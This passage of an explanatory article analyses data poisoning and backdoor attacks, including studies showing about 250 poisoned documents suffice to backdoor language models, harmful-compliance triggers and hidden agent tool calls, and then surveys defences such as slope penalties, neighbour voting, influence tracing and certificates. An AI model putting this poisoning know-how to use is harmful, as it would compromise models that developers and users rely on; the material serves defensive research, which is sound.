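Seddik and Seddik report that even in their image experiments, they trained the neuron on 10,000 points drawn from Gaussians fitted to the images' means and covariances, not on the images themselves. They also compared ordinary neural networks trained in lazy and feature-learning regimes. On synthetic data and three image collections, feature learning lowered the required trigger strength at every fraction they plotted.

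The theorem assumes that the neuron already has the right feature. With u fixed, the model is still linear in its trained weights, so choosing u takes the place of learning a feature. To test this choice, Seddik and Seddik trained u along with the other weights in an example with π = 10%. The cosine between the learned direction and the trigger was 0.95 at α = 4 and 0.64 at α = 16, and the attack success rate stayed within 0.03 of the best achievable.

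A learned feature that is only partly aligned with the trigger can matter more than the linear term. The estimated threshold is a cosine of roughly π^(1/4), where π is the poisoned fraction. This is 0.32 when π is 1% and 0.1 when π is 0.01%. A random direction among 784 pixels typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the trigger, so a random feature that stayed frozen during training would contribute little.

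These results don't prove a theorem about a single poison, because the loss is an average over an infinite population, in which one example has no weight. The experiments poisoned between 1% and 36% of one class, and even 1% of about 5,000 examples is 50 poisons. Substituting 1/5,000 for π in the formulas would make the assumption about u hard to defend. Training can find the trigger by averaging over fifty poisons, since they have little in common except their class and the trigger, but with only one poison the trigger is mixed with everything else in that picture.

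### Why the two results agree

The fixed-feature analysis overstates the danger of the colliding frog and understates the danger of a small poisoned fraction. These results are consistent because training changes the features in ways that lower the training loss in both cases, but the two poisons require different changes.

The doctored frog's label matches nearly everything in the picture, so the network can fit it by correcting the features that made it resemble an airplane. This correction doesn't change the prediction on the real airplane. The network can't fit a striped truck labelled "deer" in the same way, because better truck features conflict more with the label. If many trucks share the stripes and the wrong label, a feature that responds to stripes lowers the loss on all of them, and it then also affects the predictions on every other striped truck.

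The comparisons also have different baselines. Shafahi and colleagues compared training one layer with training all of them. Seddik and Seddik compared a linear classifier with the same classifier given one extra feature, chosen to match the trigger.

Hayase and Oh's single poison lies between these cases. It has a wrong label and a trigger, but the network could fit it using some peculiarity of that one photograph instead of stripes in general. The gap between their kernel model and the trained network is wide for one poison and narrow for thirty, which is consistent with this, although unfinished training could also explain it. A single poison can still work when the network learns features, since Peinemann and colleagues' attack succeeds on trained ReLU networks when the attacker may use a large trigger.

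### About 250 documents

For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter much more than their share of the training data. For the 2025 study *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

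The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the poisons taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success.

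Seddik and Seddik offer their budget curve as a mechanism for this finding, but the curve predicts a weaker attack on larger models. The poisoned share fell by a factor of 22 between the smallest and the largest model. Under the π^(−1/4) law, the trigger would have to become 2.2 times as strong to compensate. The experiment used the same trigger phrase throughout, and the attack did not weaken.

The Gaussian clouds contain clean variation in every direction, so more clean data makes a given number of poisons harder to detect, but clean text almost never contains a rare phrase. The ridge analysis of an unused trigger direction shows that the number of poisons needed can stay constant even without feature learning. With m copies of the poison and k copies of its clean twin, the penalty term was proportional to 1/m + 1/k. As k grows, 1/k approaches zero and only m matters, provided that the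 penalty does not grow with the dataset.

Clarke and colleagues derive the same dependence for language models. Under their formula, a model trained with unlimited clean data of the right kind picks up a fraction 1/(1 + c/m) of the poisoned behaviour, where m is the number of poisoned examples and c depends on the penalty and the size of the trigger feature. With an illustrative c of 1,500, this fraction is 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples, 25% for 500 and 0.07% for one. In their experiments, a model with eight billion parameters began to learn a backdoor from about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones. Adding more clean data weakened the effect once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example.

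Training dynamics may also explain why the attack needs a constant number of poisons. Pretraining usually passes over each document once, so each poison changes the weights only once. If clean documents rarely undo that change, the total effect depends on how many poisons the model has trained on. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned text to learn the backdoor. When they put more poisons in each batch, which spread the same number over fewer steps, the attack needed more poisons. However, long training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

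The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the task. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden tool calls in AI agents, found that across 161 fine-tuning runs no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data. The attack mentioned at the start, which poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues' *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). That share was about 100 million tokens, yet the smallest model ran the attacker's command in at most 13.1% of triggered tests.

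These experiments support one conclusion of the single-poison analysis, that a large clean dataset does not protect a model merely by making the poison's share tiny. They do not show that one poison is enough. In every model that Souly and colleagues trained, 100 poisoned documents failed to create a backdoor, and backdoors appeared only after a model had seen somewhere between 100 and 250.

A document also contains many training points (x_p, y_p), because language models learn to predict each token from those before it. Every poisoned document had 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish after the trigger, so the 250 documents held roughly 160,000 poisoned predictions. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, points out that an attacker who could get a single web page into the training data could make the page longer.

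## What the analysis offers defenders

With a ridge penalty, adding a poison changes the prediction at a triggered input by

[s(x_p, x_a) / (s(x_p, x_p) + λ)] × (y_p − f(x_p)).

A defender has some control over every term. Increasing λ weakens the faintest poisons most, and making the model less sensitive to small input changes has a similar effect. Searching the data for large label errors can remove the poison before training, and an upper bound on the whole expression can prove that a prediction is safe.

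### Penalising steep responses

A poisoned model has to output −1 for a plain truck and 1 for the same truck with faint stripes, so its prediction must change steeply between them. The perturbations that Hayase and Oh plotted have a length of at most about 6.4, which requires an average slope of at least 0.31. A truck picture and a deer picture of typical length, at right angles to each other, are 78 apart, so a slope of 0.026 is enough to separate them. The poison requires a slope 12 times as steep, and fainter stripes would require an even steeper one.

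Granziol adds a penalty on steep slopes to the training objective:

mean of L + (κ/2) × mean of ‖∇ₓL‖².

L is the loss on one example, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input pixels, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. In a linear model on raw pixels, the slope is the same everywhere, so the penalty is just more ridge regularisation. For the Gaussian kernel, he shows that the penalty acts like a longer length scale.

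A longer length scale makes the poison harder to distinguish from its clean counterpart, but this protects the model only if something also stops it from fitting both labels. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the clean input is at 0, the poison at 0.1 and the triggered input at 1. If the model fits every label exactly, tripling the length scale raises the transfer ratio from 6.38 to 9.51. With λ = 0.01, the same change lowers the ratio from 2.33 to 0.95.

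The penalty that limits the poisoned point's influence also limits how well the model fits correct labels. Granziol proves that in the kernel model, a stronger penalty always reduces the capacity to fit data and raises the training error.

With squared loss, ∇ₓL is the training error times the slope of the prediction, so an example that the model fits exactly adds nothing to the penalty on ∇ₓL, however steep the prediction is there. Granziol's kernel analysis avoids this problem by penalising the slope of the prediction itself. In a real network, the penalty on ∇ₓL may delay a backdoor more than prevent it, which would fit his finding that five times as much training revived an attack that had nearly failed.

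His main experiments used a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with an L-shaped mark as the trigger and between 0.1% and 3% of the data poisoned. Without data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training pictures), a stronger penalty made the attack less successful but always cost test accuracy. Augmentation alone did not stop the attack. With both, the attacker had to poison a much larger share of the data. These are the results for 2% poisoned data with augmentation, after 90 epochs:

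| κ | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9 | 82.1 |
| 30,000 | 79.2 | 72.0 |
| 100,000 | 75.2 | 6.6 |

Moving from the weakest penalty to the strongest nearly eliminates the backdoor and lowers accuracy by 5.7 points. The full loss is probably larger, since even the weakest penalty may reduce accuracy. Granziol concludes that the combination produces the first networks immune to data poisoning, but that claim is too strong because the attack returns with longer training.

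A defender can use the penalty without knowing which point is the poison, or whether there is one. The theory assumes fixed features. The networks in the experiments learned their features, but each experiment used at least about 50 poisons, so the results don't show how much the penalty helps against a single one.

### Near-duplicates with opposite labels

A strong, faint poison sits right beside a clean picture with the opposite label, and this should make it easy to find. In the kernel model, one matrix inversion is enough to search the whole training set. Let K now include the poison, and let α = K⁻¹y. The earlier derivation found 1/s(x_p, x_p) in the corner of K⁻¹. The order of the training points is arbitrary, so the same holds for each of them:

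self-coupling of point i = 1/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, and label error of point i = αᵢ/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

The label error and self-coupling of point i are both measured relative to a model trained on all the other points. The squared label error divided by the self-coupling is the amount that point i adds to the squared length of the weight vector, which makes it a natural score for how suspicious the point is.

In the two-feature example, with a clean truck at (1, 0) and the poison at (1, 0.5), the poison scores 16. The clean truck scores slightly higher, at 16.2, because a model trained only on the poison classifies the clean truck as a deer. The score therefore identifies the conflicting pair but not which label is wrong. A person who looks at the two images will see that both show trucks, so the deer label is wrong, but a defender without time to look can drop both points.

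A vote among more neighbours can settle the question automatically. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) flags a training point if its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours in feature space. The rule flags the striped truck labelled "deer" because most of its neighbours are trucks. The plain truck passes because it has many trucks nearby and only one false deer. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, still uses this rule as a baseline, with k equal to the number of examples per class.

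The 2019 paper tested the rule on clean-label attacks like the doctored frog, which lies among airplanes in feature space. No one seems to have tested it directly on a single faint poison with a wrong label, although this would be easy to do with Hayase and Oh's poisons. The case for using the rule on such a poison therefore rests on geometry, which is favourable because a faint poison is far closer to its twin than unrelated pictures are to each other.

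The defender should compute neighbours using features from a network that has not trained on the suspect labels. Granziol's poisoned network had moved triggered pictures towards the attacker's class, where their neighbours would share the false label.

An attacker can start from a private photograph so that the poison has no twin in the dataset, but this weakens the attack, as the leftover calculation showed. Adding many similar poisons evades the check better, because they become one another's nearest neighbours. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) deals with such clusters by taking a vote among a point's nearest neighbours and another among twice as many, and flagging the point if the results differ.

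Some defences work only against groups of poisons. Activation clustering, another of *SAGE*'s baselines, splits each class into two clusters by last-layer activations and flags the smaller one. It relies on the poisons forming their own cluster, which a single poison can hardly do.

Large poisons need a different check. Peinemann and colleagues' poison has no clean counterpart, so defenders cannot look for a conflicting pair. It should stand out by its height above the span of the clean features, or by its isolation. EPIC, a method *SAGE* also describes, clusters training examples by their gradients and drops isolated ones during training. A limit on length would miss some of these poisons, which were no longer than clean examples. At test time, such a limit would catch the oversized CIFAR-10 trigger but not the one on Spambase.

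### Tracing a bad prediction to its cause

Sometimes the first sign of a backdoor is a wrong answer. In the kernel model, the inverse that exposed the conflicting pair also shows which of the two caused it. Removing point i lowers the prediction at x_a by

[K⁻¹k(X, x_a)]ᵢ × label error of point i.

The first factor is the transfer ratio of point i. In the two-feature example, the poisoned model predicts 3 for the triggered truck. Removing the poison corrects the prediction to −1, but removing the clean truck only lowers it to 1.2, which is still wrong.

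For trained networks, *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one test picture that the model gets wrong because of the attack. It computes an influence score for every training picture, where a high score means the picture supports the wrong answer. It then gives the test picture a random label, blurs, rotates or recolours it, and computes the scores again. The scores of poisoned pictures fall after nearly every such change, while those of clean pictures show no clear trend. The method flags a training picture if its score falls far enough after almost all the changes, and the defender retrains without the flagged pictures.

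Li and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 with three attacks. One hides a faint pattern across the whole image, BadNets adds a patch, and Witches' Brew makes subtle changes to correctly labelled images. The table compares *Δ-Influence* with EK-FAC, the ordinary influence method on which it builds. Each cell gives the percentage of flagged images that were poisoned, then the percentage of poisoned images that were flagged.

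| Data and attack | EK-FAC | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 2.9 / 100 | 13.3 / 100 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 0.8 / 17.4 | 3.3 / 19.4 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 2.8 / 67.1 | 17.6 / 99.1 |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 0.9 / 96.8 | 2.9 / 100 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.4 / 47.2 | 2.1 / 62.4 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 3.2 / 70.0 | 37.3 / 96.9 |

After retraining, the attack's success rate was below 5% in all six cases with *Δ-Influence*, and in three with the next best methods. However, most of the flagged pictures were clean. For the faint pattern on CIFAR-10, *Δ-Influence* flagged about 3,300 clean pictures along with the 500 poisons, while EK-FAC flagged nearly 17,000, a third of the training set.

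On CIFAR-10, the method found only 19.4% of the Witches' Brew poisons, but removing them ended the attack completely. Removing the other 80.6% left its success rate at 100%.

The kernel formulas suggest why ordinary influence scores are bad at finding poisons. The score multiplies the error on the test picture by the error on the training picture. If the defender uses the model's wrong answer as the test label, the test error is almost zero because the model is confident in that answer. A random label makes the error large, so the scores are easier to distinguish from noise. In an ablation, changing only the label found most of the poisons in five of the six cases but flagged many more clean pictures. Changing the image as well mainly reduced those false alarms.

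The random label does not change the other factor, which is still zero for a poison that the model fits exactly. *Δ-Influence* therefore depends on the network not fitting its labels perfectly. It needs only one bad prediction, and its design does not require many poisons, but the CIFAR tests had at least 125. Because it uses gradients at the trained weights, it allows the features to change during training, although each score is still a first-order estimate.

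### Proving that a prediction is safe

A certificate is a proof that no attack of a stated kind and size can change a prediction. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) gave the first exact certificate for neural networks under poisoning. It covers attackers who can flip a limited number of training labels but can't change the inputs.

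The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel (NTK). An infinitely wide network trained with a type of hinge loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a linear classifier, on the NTK's features. The attacker seeks the label flips that do the most damage after retraining, so the attacker's optimisation problem contains the training problem. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, and a set of equations and inequalities describes its solution exactly. Sabanayagam and colleagues use these to merge the two problems into a single mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve. If the worst flips leave the sign of the prediction unchanged, the prediction is safe, and otherwise the solver has found an attack that works.

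They applied the method mainly to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. On a two-class citation dataset with 20 labelled papers, a budget of 5% lets the attacker flip one label. The best graph network was provably correct on 79.1% of test papers, compared with 22.7% for an ordinary neural network that ignored the citations. For both figures, the attacker can choose a different flip for each test paper. If the attacker must use the same flip for every test paper, about 66% of the ordinary network's predictions are safe.

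This method's running time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, which limits it to a few hundred labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster method. In kernel regression, each training point contributes its label times its transfer ratio, and the prediction is the sum of these contributions. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so the worst attack flips the largest contributions first, and sorting them gives the certificate. In the example, the triggered truck's prediction of 3 is the sum of 1 from the clean truck and 2 from the poison, so flipping only the poison's label changes the prediction to −1.

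A strongly regularised support vector machine has the same simple structure. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used it to certify some CIFAR-10 predictions against up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training labels. Their weakly regularised kernel models came close to the worst case, in which a single flip changes the prediction, and the transfer ratio predicts the same weakness.

These certificates do not cover a picture that an attacker adds after the defender computes them. They can still help if the defender computes them on the data as received, with the striped truck already included. A certificate against one label flip then guarantees that correcting any single label would leave the prediction unchanged. With its correct label, the striped truck would have almost no label error and usually little effect, so the poison is unlikely to have caused a certified prediction.

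*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) covers the opposite case, in which the attacker makes small changes to training inputs but leaves the labels correct. For backdoors, the attacker may also change the test input. The method bounds how much each kernel value can change and then solves a similar program. It never certifies an unsafe prediction, but it can fail to certify a safe one, especially when the allowed changes are large. It would apply to faint stripes on correctly labelled pictures, but not to an added picture of a truck labelled "deer".

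All three certificates assume fixed features and cover one or several poisoned points. They hold exactly for infinitely wide networks, or with high probability for very wide ones. The CIFAR-10 result is even closer to the model in Hayase and Oh's analysis, because it certifies a wide linear network trained on features that another network had extracted from unlabelled images. The certificates give no guarantee for networks that learn their features from poisoned data, because estimates from lazy training can understate the risk.

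One kind of certificate avoids this assumption. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. An added poison lands in one part and can change one vote, which reduces the winner's lead by at most two. So no single poison, faint or large, can overturn a lead of three votes, whatever the classifiers learn. However, each classifier trains on little data. With 1,000 parts, a CIFAR-10 classifier has 50 pictures to learn from. Features from a shared network would help, but if the attacker can add pictures, that network may have trained on the poison too.
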